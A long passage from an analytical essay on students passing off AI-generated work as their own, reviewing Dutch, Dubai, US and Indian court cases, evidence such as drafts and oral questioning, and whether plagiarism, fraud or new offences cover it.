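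The examination board, which handles suspected fraud, did not believe him. It annulled his results for the thesis course, excluded him from the course for a year and told him he could no longer graduate with honours. It argued that the nonexistent works also appeared in the main text, where some were the only support for a claim, and that by citing them he had given the impression that he had studied them.

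The University of Groningen's appeals board upheld the finding on 31 March 2026 for two main reasons (*CBE Z26002057 Fraude*). First, the examination board had given several examples of nonexistent works in the main text, and the student had not disputed them. Second, the draft he handed in on 2 June 2025, two weeks before the final version, already contained "incorrect use of sources". The appeals board concluded that the errors could not have arisen at the last moment, as he claimed they had.

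The Council of State cleared the student on 12 August in case 202601424/1/A2. OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026) ("AI makes a mess of Groningen student's thesis") reports that the examination board had objected to eleven references. Eight matched real works in an earlier version of the reference list. The court searched for the other three itself and traced them to real articles, one of which the thesis supervisor had emailed to the student. In *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* (2026), Linthorst notes that the court rarely does such research, since it normally checks only whether a university followed the rules. The judges needed only a simple search and said the student's explanation should have prompted the university to try one.

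The press and the appeals board give different accounts of the earlier drafts. Linthorst writes that the student could show an earlier list with no invented references, while the appeals board found faults in the draft of 2 June. Both may be right, because OOG Groningen mentions only "an earlier version" of the list, which could be older than 2 June. "Incorrect use of sources" is also broad enough to cover a real article that the student cited in the text but forgot to list. According to Linthorst, the three references that the judges searched for were of that kind. A fault in the June draft would count against the student only if it involved an invented work.

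The appeals board's other reason was worse. It treated the examples from the main text as established because the student had not contradicted them, but at least three of the works that the university took to be fictitious were real. Students who know they have made a mess of their references may well accept whatever the examination board tells them, so looking the works up is more reliable than relying on a student's silence.

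The university had to assess the thesis after all, but the examiner could decide how much to lower the grade for the student's careless errors in the list. According to OOG Groningen, the court held that a panel must consider the number and seriousness of the errors and the student's explanation for them. The student would probably have won under the balance-of-probabilities standard too, because all eleven works had been found, which left little to suggest that he had relied on invented ones.

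### The Rotterdam and Maastricht cases

The master's programme in media and business at Erasmus University Rotterdam allowed AI only if students submitted a statement with their work listing their prompts and the parts of the output they had used, so that the lecturer could still assess what they themselves knew. One student submitted no statement with her first assignment and an incomplete one with her second. She had been short of time and had AI compile the bibliographies, which contained invented references. She said that the text of both papers was accurate.

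The Council of State ruled against her. It held that a bibliography is a full part of the work, so an accurate text did not help her. It also distinguished her case from that of the Groningen student, who had asked ChatGPT only to rearrange references he already had. The distinction is sound, because master's students have to show that they can find the literature, and she had left that to a chatbot.

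Her case also shows how a disclosure rule can make proof easier. The university needed to show that she had used AI, which was clear, and that a required statement was missing or incomplete, which anyone could check. It did not need to estimate how much of a paper came from AI. Without such a rule, a programme would have had to prove much more from the same bibliographies.

In the third case, a European law student at Maastricht University denied using AI at all. Cursor reports that the examination board alleged AI use in three of her four weekly literature reviews, which had conspicuous errors in years, titles, page numbers and journal names. The university published an anonymised appeal decision, dated 5 March 2026, that appears to concern the same student, but it describes three faulty references out of four. Either the press confused references with assignments or the court considered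 more of her work than that decision covers.

According to the decision, one reference had a real title but the year, journal and issue number of a different article. Another had an incomplete title and the wrong year, issue and pages. The last had the wrong year, journal and pages. She could not produce the sources as cited when the examiner asked to see them, and attributed the errors to dyslexia. The examination board accepted that dyslexia can lead people to swap words and digits, but argued that these errors went beyond human mistakes. The appeals board also rejected her explanation, saying that dyslexia could not account for titles that did not match the journal.

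These errors suggest AI use, since language models often assemble a false reference from parts of real ones. They are weaker evidence than a wholly invented work, however, because someone who copies from the wrong line of their notes can also join one article's title to another's details. The appeals board says that the university had shown AI use "with high probability" and, a few sentences later, that it had proved fraud beyond reasonable doubt. These are different standards, and the board does not explain how it got from one to the other.

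The student gave the Council of State a fuller explanation, saying that she had been in a hurry with a poor internet connection and had relied on her memory and incomplete notes. She submitted the notes to show how the errors arose, but the judges did not find the errors in them. They acknowledged that they had no conclusive proof, but ruled against her because they considered fraud the best explanation.

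The best available explanation can still be more likely false than true, as when a panel gives three explanations probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. To meet the Dutch standard, a court has to find the alternatives barely credible, not just less likely. The student had produced her notes to show where the errors came from, so the absence of those errors from the notes made her account considerably weaker. It did not refute her account completely, because a mistake made from memory would not appear in any notes. The judges may have had good reasons to dismiss that possibility, such as the number of errors, but this case is much closer than the one from Rotterdam.

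A panel can also infer too much from invented or garbled references. They suggest that AI produced or altered the references, but they are weak evidence of who wrote the paragraphs, as the Groningen case shows. The Maastricht appeals board nevertheless concluded from the references that AI had generated "the submitted work". Whether AI was used only for the references or also for the text may not matter much in a short literature review, whose whole purpose is to find and assess sources, but it would matter a great deal in a 60-page thesis.

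### The Dubai thesis

On 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a university's decision to dismiss a master's student in international dispute resolution law. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that the university accused him in December 2023 of submitting a thesis that was not his own work. Two months later, an investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that the student had generated parts of it with AI and had copied other material without proper acknowledgement. He sued to be reinstated and asked for 100,000 dirhams in compensation.

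The student argued that detection software was unreliable and could not prove misconduct. The court accepted that people have concerns about detectors, but found that these concerns did not undermine the other evidence. An expert appointed during the earlier appeal had checked the thesis and found inaccurate legal references and court rulings that did not exist. The student objected that the expert was not supposed to examine the contents of the thesis, but the court replied that checking its references was relevant to whether the work was honest.

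The expert in the Dubai case and the judges in the Groningen case both looked for the works behind suspicious references. The judges found them, but the expert did not. If a law thesis cites a ruling by court and date and no such ruling is on record, few innocent explanations are plausible.

The false rulings also made the reliability of detectors much less important. A law student who presents a nonexistent judgment as real has done something seriously wrong, whether the student or a chatbot invented it. The court therefore upheld a finding of academic misconduct without relying on the software. That approach works only when the text contains errors of this kind. If a chatbot had written the essay with accurate references, the university's only evidence would have been the detector result, the copied passages and whatever the student said about the work.

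### Drafts and version histories

The Groningen student's earlier draft helped his case more than anything he said. The examination board had argued that drafts do not count because examiners assess only the final version. That is right for grading, but a draft is often the best record of where a reference came from.

A draft is most persuasive when someone else has held a copy since before the accusation. A student who produces an "old" reference list only after a hearing could have written it after being accused. That doubt does not apply to a draft in the supervisor's inbox, or to the supervisor's own email with one of the disputed articles. A saved chat would also have been useful. If it had shown eleven real references going into ChatGPT and eleven altered ones coming out, the case would not have needed to go to court.

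Version history, the record that programs such as Google Docs keep of changes to a file, can show how an essay was written. It might show the essay growing over three weeks, with false starts and a paragraph that moved twice. This supports the student's claim to have written it, because people who write their own essays usually leave such traces. It might instead show 1,500 finished words arriving at once, shortly before the deadline. This is suspicious, but the student may have written the essay in another program and pasted it in, so the lecturer should ask for the original file before drawing a conclusion.

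A version history records how words entered a document, so even one that shows gradual writing cannot rule out that a chatbot supplied the argument. A missing history proves even less, because some students write by hand or offline, and nobody may have told them to keep anything. A university that wants to use version histories should tell students when it sets the assignment that they need to keep them. Otherwise it makes students prove their innocence, although the burden of proof is on the university.

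### Oral questioning

A lecturer can also ask the student to explain the work. Maastricht University (2026) published another appeal decision, about a constitutional law paper that Turnitin had given a score of 100%. A tutor then questioned the student and found that she could not explain central concepts or reproduce the main steps of her argument, and that her written English was far better than her spoken English. These findings were the main evidence after the Turnitin score. She denied using AI.

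The appeals board held that a Turnitin report cannot be decisive on its own, even at 100%, and that a panel must consider it together with other concrete and verifiable facts. The ruling is sensible, but both the university and the board describe the score as a 100% probability that the student used AI, whereas Turnitin describes it as the proportion of the text that its software identifies as AI-written. A score of 100% therefore means that the software flagged the whole paper, not that it is certain to be right.

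The student could answer most of the other evidence. The interview took place more than a month after the assignment, she was under stress, and she had used a dictionary for the words she could not explain. She also said that she has time to think about her phrasing when she writes in English, but not when she speaks it. That is true of nearly everyone who studies in a second language, so the gap between her spoken and written English should have counted for little. The board accepted that the delay could explain why she had forgotten her exact wording, but not why she could not explain the paper's central ideas. It upheld the finding of fraud, and her failure to explain those ideas is the best reason it gives.

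The board also relied on the paper's "mechanical and generic" structure. That description is hard to verify, and it probably adds little to the Turnitin score. Generic prose can itself lead a detector to flag a text, so a panel that counts both may be counting the same evidence twice.

Independent evidence can strengthen the case against a student whose essay a detector has flagged. If a detector flags 90% of AI essays and 5% of human ones, a flag is 18 times as likely for an AI essay. If AI wrote 5% of the essays, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 1 to 19 before a flag and 18 to 19 after it, which is the 49% in the table. If students who submitted AI work are also four times as likely as honest students to fail an oral examination on it, the odds that a flagged student who fails submitted AI work are 72 to 19, or 79%. That is well above the balance of probabilities but short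 of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The factor of four is illustrative, because an oral examination's value depends on how soon it takes place and what the examiner asks.

Asking students about the choices they made in an essay is more revealing than asking about its wording. A student who wrote an essay on judicial review may not remember a particular sentence, but should be able to say why the essay discusses one case at length and leaves another out. Ideally, the examiner would not know the detector's score, because someone who has just seen 100% may take ordinary hesitation for a sign of guilt.

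Oral questioning tests understanding, which is only indirect evidence of authorship. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may explain it well, and an anxious student may explain their own essay badly. Oral questioning is therefore often more useful in assessment than in an investigation. If every student discusses their essay for ten minutes and the discussion counts towards the mark, a student who cannot explain the argument loses marks, and the lecturer does not have to prove where the text came from.

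## Treating AIgiarism as an existing offence

Once a panel is satisfied that a chatbot wrote an essay, it still has to name the rule that the student broke. A university whose rules never mention AI can argue that it needs no new one:

1. Academic rules already forbid people to misrepresent who did a piece of work.
2. Someone who commits AIgiarism misrepresents who did the work.
3. So academic rules already forbid AIgiarism.

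The second premise is true by definition. The first is harder to assess, because many universities list specific offences instead of banning misrepresentation in general, and submitting a chatbot's essay may not fit any of them.

The University of Cambridge's *Definition of Academic Misconduct* combines the two approaches. It forbids students from gaining an unfair academic advantage in formal assessment, or doing anything "likely to undermine the integrity essential to scholarship and research", and then lists offences such as plagiarism and contract cheating. A student who submits a chatbot's essay as their own breaks the general rule even if no listed offence applies. A general rule gives students little guidance, however. Most would realise that it forbids an essay written by AI, but could not tell whether it forbids an AI-written outline.

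### Plagiarism

Many definitions of plagiarism refer to another person's work, which lets a student object that a chatbot is not a person. Universities can remove that objection by changing a few words. The University of Oxford used to define plagiarism as presenting "someone else's work or ideas as your own". The current definition, on its *Plagiarism* page, refers to work or ideas "from another source" and expressly includes material that AI generated "wholly or in part".

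Oxford's new definition of plagiarism exempts AI material when the student had prior authorisation to use AI, for example because of a disability. Read literally, this excuses a student who had permission to use a chatbot and then hid what it wrote. Oxford probably did not intend this, since the definition is meant to make students acknowledge their sources. The definition also does not cover a student who uses a chatbot without permission but labels every sentence it wrote, because plagiarism requires a lack of full acknowledgement. That student breaks a separate Oxford rule, which allows AI in assessments only with specific authorisation.

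Stanislaus State, a campus of California State University, avoids this problem. Under its policy, students plagiarise if they knowingly claim as their own something that came from another person or "a generative AI model". The offence still centres on the false claim, regardless of whether the student had permission, and the policy only adds AI to the sources it covers.

The University of California, Santa Barbara, by contrast, lists the use of AI programs "without prior approval" as plagiarism, according to Cal Poly's *Rationales for Updates to Academic Integrity Policy*. Under that wording, a student who openly says which paragraphs came from a chatbot could still be found to have plagiarised. The student has disobeyed an instruction, but calling this plagiarism is confusing because they haven't claimed credit for the chatbot's work.

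Cambridge has kept the older wording. Its definition of plagiarism covers "someone else's" ideas, words or data, and other material "produced by them", which is hard to apply to a chatbot. A separate university page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, states that using unacknowledged AI content as one's own in work that counts towards a grade is academic misconduct, unless the assessment brief says otherwise, but it does not call this plagiarism. Guidance from Cambridge's mathematics faculty likewise lists AI use alongside plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating.

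Oxford and Cambridge therefore forbid much the same conduct under different headings, and both had to write something new to make this clear. Someone who thinks existing offences are enough can fairly reply that Oxford only updated an old offence, as legislators do when they extend the law of theft to electronic money. But this shows only that universities can easily extend their rules to AIgiarism, whereas the argument above claims that every rule already covers it.

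### Research misconduct

The US federal rule on research misconduct has not had such an update. HHS published the *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* in 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, but its definitions do not mention AI. The definition of plagiarism still refers to "another person's" work. The background section mentions AI only as a means of detecting falsified images.

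Nobody at OpenAI wrote the paragraph or has seen it, which weakens any argument that ChatGPT's words belong to OpenAI for this purpose. Someone could make that argument because the rule counts corporations as persons and APA style names OpenAI as the author of a chat. But when a researcher calculates an average in Microsoft's spreadsheet program, the result is not Microsoft's, and it would be strange to say that the researcher had plagiarised Microsoft by reporting it.

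The rule also excludes "authorship or credit disputes" from plagiarism. A professor who is listed as first author on a paper that a junior colleague mostly wrote may misrepresent who did the work without committing federal research misconduct. The rule was therefore never a general ban on false claims about who did the research, so the first premise of the argument for existing rules is false for this rule.

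In December 2025, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science outside medicine, added AI to its definition of misconduct. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a person commits directly or through other people, entities or tools, "including artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools". A researcher who has a chatbot reword a colleague's paper is therefore still responsible for the result. But the change concerns how people commit misconduct, and does not state that a chatbot's own text can be plagiarised. It therefore remains difficult to treat the use of AI text as plagiarism if the text takes nothing from any human author.

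The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has been more cautious. In a joint statement with staff of the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), NIH (2026) lists "copying substantial portions of text using AI tools without disclosure" as something that "could be plagiarism". This might mean using AI to copy other authors or copying the AI's own text. ORI is still preparing guidance, so researchers cannot yet be sure which reading is correct.

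A finding of misconduct under the HHS rule also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community. Whether undisclosed AI text counts as misconduct therefore depends partly on the field. Where journals require authors to declare AI drafting, hiding it is a departure from accepted practice. In a field with no such requirement, where many researchers draft with AI, a panel would find it much harder to show a departure.

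NIH (2025) announced that it would not consider grant applications substantially developed by AI, or containing sections that were, because it expects applicants to propose their own original ideas. This is simpler than treating AI use as plagiarism, since NIH can turn down an application without deciding whether anyone plagiarised. The approach works for a funder, which has no obligation to award anyone a grant, but a university that refuses to mark an essay has to justify the student's zero.

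### Unauthorised assistance

Stanford University applied an existing offence to AI less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. Its *BCA Guidance & Recommendations* includes a policy from 16 February 2023 under which students should treat using generative AI "analogously to assistance from another person" unless an instructor says otherwise. Students may not use AI to substantially complete an assignment or exam. They should acknowledge anything beyond incidental use, and disclose their use when in doubt.

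With this comparison, instructors can answer many questions sensibly without a list of tools. Most would let a friend explain inflation to a student or point out an unclear paragraph, but not write the conclusion. The same limits apply to a chatbot. The policy only requires students to treat a chatbot's help as they would treat a person's, so nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is a person.

Comparing AI help to human help is less helpful where an instructor tolerated human help because it was scarce. A course may encourage students to discuss problem sets because their classmates are also learning and often get stuck. A chatbot can explain the whole solution to every student in the class at any hour. An instructor who allowed discussion for years without difficulty may not want to allow this, and if so has to tell students. Stanford's policy leaves instructors free to set their own rules.

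The offence of unauthorised assistance also doesn't cover a student who hides permitted help, because hiding the help does not make it unauthorised. Stanford's advice to acknowledge AI fills this gap by adding a duty of disclosure to the older offence. Without that duty, the offence covers using AI against the rules but not the deception of presenting its output as one's own.

At Stanford, the choice of offence also affects how a case is handled. Under the university's guidance, a first case of receiving unpermitted aid usually goes to a process called Alternative Resolution if the student accepts responsibility. The guidance's examples of conduct that goes straight to the highest level of review include plagiarism in a thesis, but they include unpermitted aid only when the student obtained it through fraud, intimidation or unauthorised access. A student whose chatbot wrote a thesis chapter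 might therefore face a much milder process if the university treated the case as unpermitted aid rather than plagiarism. Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology* removes this doubt for law students by classing unattributed AI ideas, and AI text without quotation marks, as plagiarism.

### Contract cheating

AIgiarism is perhaps morally closest to contract cheating, as the comparison with a paid ghostwriter suggests. But it is hard to identify the contractor under Cambridge's definition of the offence, "contracting a third party to provide work", because a language model cannot make a contract.

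A student who subscribes to ChatGPT has agreed to OpenAI's terms and may pay the company every month. One could therefore say that the student has contracted a third party whose system provided the essay. But the contract is for access to a program, much like a contract for a word processor, and nobody at OpenAI agreed to write an essay on *Macbeth*.

This reading also makes the offence depend on where the program runs. If a student generates an essay with an open model downloaded to a laptop, no company provides anything at that point. A classmate who types the same request into ChatGPT has behaved no worse, so it would be odd if only the classmate had committed contract cheating. A university could solve this by defining the offence as having a person or a system produce the work, but "contract" would then no longer describe the offence.

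Laws against essay services offer little more help. England's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 makes it an offence to complete all or part of a student's assignment as a commercial service, and Australia banned academic cheating services in 2020. Both laws punish the supplier, not the student, and both are older than ChatGPT. A court could reasonably treat a general chatbot as a tool, even though the laws' wording might seem to cover a company whose chatbot writes essays on request. The chatbot answers everyone, and the company usually can't tell whether a request for 1,000 words on *Macbeth* came from a student or a theatre critic. A court would have less reason to treat a website as a tool if it advertises finished, undetectable assignments to students, even if a language model writes every one.

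If the supplier were convicted, the university would still have to apply its own definition to decide what the student had done.

### Fabrication

Fabrication covers invented references, a common by-product of AIgiarism. NIH and ORI staff now say that presenting nonexistent, AI-generated references as real "could constitute data fabrication". This moves towards Resnik and Hosseini's argument that citations sometimes function as data. The statement may go further than their argument, because it is not limited to reviews that count or analyse citations. But it is only a reminder, and the federal definition of fabrication still mentions only data and results. Cambridge's wording is easier to apply to invented references because it includes "other outputs or aspects of research".

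The offence of fabrication does not cover accurate AI prose. If a student signs a chatbot's faultless account of ten real clinical trials, nothing in the text is made up, and the only false claim is that the student wrote it. Counting that claim as fabrication would make every plagiarist a fabricator and erase the distinction between the two offences.

A university that relied on the offence of fabrication would therefore catch only students whose chatbots invent references. As language models invent fewer references, the offence will cover a shrinking share of AIgiarism.

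### The Dutch definition of fraud

Dutch universities commonly define fraud as conduct by a student that prevents examiners from correctly judging the student's knowledge, insight and skills. Plagiarism is one kind of fraud, and hiding notes in an exam is another. This definition covers AIgiarism without mentioning AI or settling whether a chatbot is a person, because an examiner who thinks the student wrote a chatbot's essay will misjudge the student.

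The definition also adapts to what each course assesses, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each tool. Having a chatbot correct the English in a physics report may not affect the assessment of the student's physics, but the same correction would affect the assessment in an English examination.

The phrase about preventing a correct judgement is vague, since it could mean either misleading examiners about what the student can do or leaving them without the evidence they need. A student who openly submits a chatbot's essay misleads nobody, but the examiner still cannot tell whether the student could have written one. On the second reading, this is fraud, but so is handing in a blank page, which also gives the examiner very little evidence of the student's abilities. The first reading is better, though the open use of a banned chatbot would then have to come under some other rule.

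It is also unclear how large the error must be. The marketing student whose case came before the University of Groningen's appeals board in 2026 argued that the false entries in his reference list were a mere "irregularity". He said his text was based on real literature, so the examiners could still judge him correctly. He also argued that the university may punish fraud but may only correct an irregularity. The examination board replied that its assessment form gives credit for a complete and correct reference list, so errors in the list did prevent a correct judgement.

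That reply would also count ordinary mistakes as fraud. A student who gets a publication year wrong has an incorrect reference list too, and the examiner judges it correctly by taking off marks. An error in assessed work becomes fraud only if it gives the examiner too high an opinion of the student. An invented source can do this because it suggests reading that never took place, whereas a real source with a garbled title mostly makes the student look careless.

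The definition also leaves examination boards to decide whether an honest mistake can be fraud and how to judge a course in which using AI well is one of the skills. It is of little use to journals, because their readers are not examiners.

### Fair notice in Massachusetts and India

Even if an old rule covers AIgiarism, it may be unfair to punish someone who could not have known that it did. Lawyers call this issue fair notice. It came up in two disputes that reached court in 2024, but neither fully resolved it.

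In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued school officials and the town's school committee. Federal magistrate judge Paul Levenson (2024) recounts in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that in December 2023 the school found that the student, known as RNH, and a classmate had cheated on a history project. The students were allowed to use AI to find topics and sources, but they had pasted in text it generated, including citations to books that did not exist. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one of the invented authors was called "Jane Doe".

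The parents pointed out that the school's 2023–24 handbook did not mention AI in its section on cheating and plagiarism, while the next year's did. They asked the court to order the school to raise their son's grade to a B, remove the academic sanction from his record and stop describing his use of AI as cheating.

Levenson refused on 20 November 2024. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the 47-page order held that the school's integrity rules were clear enough to cover the misuse of AI, and that the case was really about ordinary academic dishonesty. A high-achieving student should have known that pasting in AI text broke the rules, regardless of what the handbook left out.

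The order supports the argument for existing rules, but less strongly than that summary suggests, because the student had been given notice beyond the handbook. Gizmodo reports that his English teacher gave a lesson on academic integrity and AI in the first week of class. She also sent students a document telling them not to use AI without permission or paste blocks of text into assignments. The case would have been a better test of that argument if the school had said nothing about AI.

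The ruling was also on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before deciding the whole case. LCW, another law firm, notes that the judge also considered whether the student would suffer irreparable harm and whether an injunction would undermine teachers' authority. The judge found it impossible to know whether one mark would affect a college application. *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the family's attorney said the case would continue. American judges are reluctant to second-guess schools, so a refusal to intervene does not mean that the school's rules were well written.

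The Indian dispute settled even less. Kaustubh Shakkarwar, a lawyer taking a master's degree at O.P. Jindal Global University, sat a take-home exam on law and justice in a globalising world. Convergence India (2024) reports that Turnitin rated his answers 88% AI-generated and that the university's Unfair Means Committee failed him. He petitioned the Punjab and Haryana High Court.

According to BOOM, an Indian news site, he argued that he had written the answers himself, that the university had given no clear guidelines on AI, and that using AI is not plagiarism unless it infringes copyright. The last claim confuses plagiarism with copyright infringement. His complaint about guidelines deserved an answer, but it mattered only if he had not written the answers himself.

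The court never ruled on any of this, so the case is no authority for or against punishing AI use under a general rule. On 18 November 2024, the court heard that the university had issued a revised transcript showing that the student had passed (Bar and Bench, *Punjab & Haryana High Court closes plea by law student*). According to Careers360, he had passed a second exam in August, months before he sued. The court closed the case and treated the remaining issues as "academic and moot", in the words of Pandit (2024, *Punjab and Haryana High Court closes LLM student's plea against JGU*).

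How much notice a student needs depends on what they did. A student who pastes in a chatbot's essay needs no AI policy to know that they didn't write it, but one who has a chatbot suggest headings or translate a paragraph may have no way of knowing that their course forbids this. In October 2026, Basu was still urging Indian universities to say which tasks students must do without AI (*When AI becomes part of academic work, what counts as cheating?*). Without such a statement, universities can fairly punish the worst cases under existing rules, but punishing lesser uses under them is much harder to justify.

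### What each offence covers

The table covers cases where AI wrote a substantial part of the work and nobody disclosed it. The last column concerns a researcher who publishes the work instead of submitting it for a mark.

| Offence | AI text that copies no human author | Permitted AI use that the writer hides | The falsehood in an invented reference | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism of "another person's" work | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered only if the text copies a person |
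| Plagiarism, with AI text named in the rule | Covered | Usually covered | Missed | Missed if the rule is only for students |
| Unauthorised assistance | Covered if the task forbids the help | Missed, unless disclosure is a condition of permission | Missed | Usually missed |
| Contract cheating | Doubtful | Doubtful | Missed | Missed |
| Fabrication | Missed | Missed | Covered by many student rules, and perhaps by the US federal rule | Covered for false data, and perhaps for false references |
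| Fraud, as Dutch universities define it | Covered | Covered if it misleads the examiner | Covered if it suggests reading the student did not do | Missed |
| A general ban on unfair advantage and damage to research integrity | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered for people subject to the rule |

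## Making a separate offence, or giving up the category

Some researchers want universities to create a new offence for AI-generated work because existing offences cover it unevenly. Others doubt that any rule about AI use can work, and would instead change what counts as plagiarism or how universities assess students.

### The case for a separate offence

Chan argued in 2023 that AI challenges traditional definitions of academic misconduct, and that universities need to adapt them. One reason to name AI in a list of offences is to give students fair notice. Solicitors Journal's *AI in universities* leaves open what counts as AI "misuse" in different subjects, and advises universities to adopt a policy and make sure new students know it.

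Most British universities have concentrated on guidance. *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, classified 83 of 96 university AI policies as mainly educational and four as mainly about detection. The classification relied on keywords, so a policy that often mentions "learning" could still carry heavy penalties. A student can read a lot of advice about responsible AI use without finding out which uses could lead to expulsion.

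The University of Bristol lists "inappropriate use of generative artificial intelligence" as a form of cheating, alongside contract cheating and collusion, but students still have to find out which uses are inappropriate. More detailed rules can also fail. Kim and colleagues found that lecturers' intentions, their written rules and students' understanding did not always match. One student thought they could paste in AI text because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. One of the researchers had to teach a course several times before its written policy matched what they meant.

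A separate offence could also have its own scale of penalties. Liu (2026), in *生成式人工智能介入学位论文创作的合规性边界* ("The compliance boundaries of generative AI's involvement in degree theses"), distinguishes four levels of AI involvement, from help with form to generating the content, and argues that universities should not treat them all as misconduct. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* shows that penalties can vary widely; of the twelve cases proven in 2024–25, one ended in an informal reprimand, five in a permanent zero for the module and one in expulsion. The cases may have differed just as much, but a published scale like XJTLU's makes such differences in penalties easier to justify.

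Evidence is another reason for a separate offence, because a panel usually can't find a source for a chatbot's essay. Rules for an AI offence could forbid panels from finding a student guilty on a detector score alone, and require them to look at drafts. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Safeguards matter even when a student confesses, because an innocent student may confess to avoid a long investigation. However, a university could add these safeguards to its general misconduct procedure without creating a separate offence.

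### Unauthorised content generation

In 2023 ENAI proposed a broader offence, unauthorised content generation, because existing definitions of plagiarism and contract cheating may not explicitly cover AI. The offence is producing academic work, "in whole or part", for "academic credit, progression or award" with the help of "unapproved or undeclared human or technological assistance". It applies "whether or not a payment or other favour is involved". The University of Saskatchewan's *Recommendations for Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers ENAI's definition to lecturers for use in their course documents.

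This wording covers an essay from a chatbot, an essay mill or a relative, so a panel that knows a student did not write an essay does not have to prove where it came from. It also avoids the question of whether a chatbot is a person. Because it names no technology, it should not need rewriting when students move from chatbots to other tools.

The definition's phrase "in whole or part" also sets no minimum, so read literally it covers undeclared use of a spelling checker, though ENAI considers tools that affect only the form of a text generally acceptable. A university that adopts the definition should add that the help must be substantial. It should also record which kind of help each student used, so that it can count chatbot cases separately from essay-mill cases. Journals would need a different rule, because authors do not usually submit articles for academic credit.

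### AI ghostwriting in China's degree law

China came close to naming AI in national legislation. Article 33 of its 2023 draft degree law would have let universities revoke a degree if the thesis involved plagiarism, forgery, falsified data or 人工智能代写, "artificial intelligence ghostwriting". Times Higher Education reported that the law, if passed, would probably be the first national law to deal directly with chatbots in education.

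China's legislature passed the final version of its academic degrees law in April 2024, and the law took effect in January 2025. It does not mention AI. Article 37 lists ghostwriting, plagiarism and forgery as examples, as does the official summary, Xinhua's *China adopts academic degrees law* (2024).

The change may have widened the rule. The draft named ghostwriting only by AI, so human ghostwriting was covered only by its catch-all phrase about other misconduct. The final law uses 代写, which means writing on someone's behalf, whoever or whatever does it. On this reading, AI ghostwriting is still an offence but no longer a separate one. That would fit the view of an expert interviewed by China Daily (2023), who thought the draft was fundamentally about students committing fraud instead of writing their own papers.

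A student could argue that the new law uses "ghostwriting" in the narrower sense of China's 2012 rules on thesis fraud, which refer to ghostwriting "by another person" (由他人代写). The university could answer that the legislature left out "by another person". Keeping the reference to AI in the law would have prevented this argument.

In practice, Chinese universities generally treat AI ghostwriting as misconduct and rely mainly on the results of outside companies' detectors, according to Wang (2026) in *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思* ("Technical and legal reflections on using AI detection against AI-written theses"). This reliance is hard to reconcile with the law's procedural protections. A university must tell the student the facts and reasons behind a proposed revocation and hear their defence, as Changhao (2024) explains in *April 2024*. If the main fact is a percentage from a detector, the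 student has very little to respond to.

Many universities have set a limit on that percentage. Since January 2026, Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics has tested every postgraduate thesis separately for copied and AI-generated text. Its limit for AI text is 15% in a doctoral thesis, 20% in a full-time master's thesis and 25% in a part-time one. The university also forbids students from using AI to generate a thesis's central ideas, analysis or conclusions, whatever the percentage. In the first half of 2026, it tested 1,048 candidates' theses and found too much copied text in 28 and too much apparent AI text in 23. All of these theses passed after revision.

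Setting a limit on AI-detection scores gives AI its own category and produces clear statistics, but it does not measure AIgiarism. A student could get below the limit by rewording a chatbot's argument, while another might have to rewrite their own sentences. Huanqiu's *毕业论文将检测AIGC率 今后该如何界定使用边界?* ("Graduation theses will be tested for AI text: where should the limits be?") reports limits from 15% to 40%, so a thesis scoring 30% would pass at some universities and fail at others. A student interviewed for the article writes out ideas in everyday language and has a model make them sound academic, which can produce a high score even though the ideas are the student's.

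### Objections to naming AI

Rules about a new technology can go out of date quickly. *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (Grove, 2026) reports on Igor Chirikov's study of 31,692 syllabuses from a public university in Texas, dated 2021 to 2025. Lecturers introduced strict bans after ChatGPT's release, then relaxed them in every field except the arts and humanities. A university that had based a separate offence on the bans of 2023 would already have needed to revise it.

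A lecturer may ban chatbots one year and allow them the next. This is a good objection to listing forbidden tools or uses in a university-wide rule, but a much weaker objection to an offence of concealment, because the lecturer can expect students to be honest about their chatbot use in both years. A university could therefore define the offence as hiding substantial AI help and let each course decide what help to allow.

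AI is also part of ordinary writing software. The Chinese news site iFeng reported that 94% of students in a March 2026 HEPI survey said they had used generative AI in assessed work. An offence of using AI would cover almost all of these students, and lecturers would have to choose whom to pursue. An offence limited to substantial, undisclosed help would avoid this, though panels would still have to decide what is substantial.

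Overlapping offences can also lead to inconsistent penalties. Suppose two students each submit a chatbot's essay as their own. One panel calls it plagiarism and gives a zero for the essay, while another calls it AI misconduct and gives a zero for the module. A third panel might find a student guilty of both offences and punish the same deception twice. Under the University of Southampton's *Regulations Governing Academic Responsibility and Conduct 2025-26*, a breach may fall into more than one category. The University of Leeds' *Postgraduate Researcher Academic Misconduct Procedure* allows the university to investigate a researcher for several offences in one assessment.

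Academic offences overlapped before AI, and universities can deal with the overlap by treating one false claim of authorship as one offence, whatever they call it. An invented reference would still justify a second charge if the student knew the cited work did not exist, because that is a separate lie.

### Recorded cases in British universities

The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), published in June, reported the results of freedom of information requests to 155 British universities, of which 131 provided some data. Proven AI misconduct rose from 1.6 cases per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, when there were almost 7,000 cases. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24. Early figures for 2024–25 suggested rates of about 7.5 for AI misconduct and 8.5 for plagiarism.

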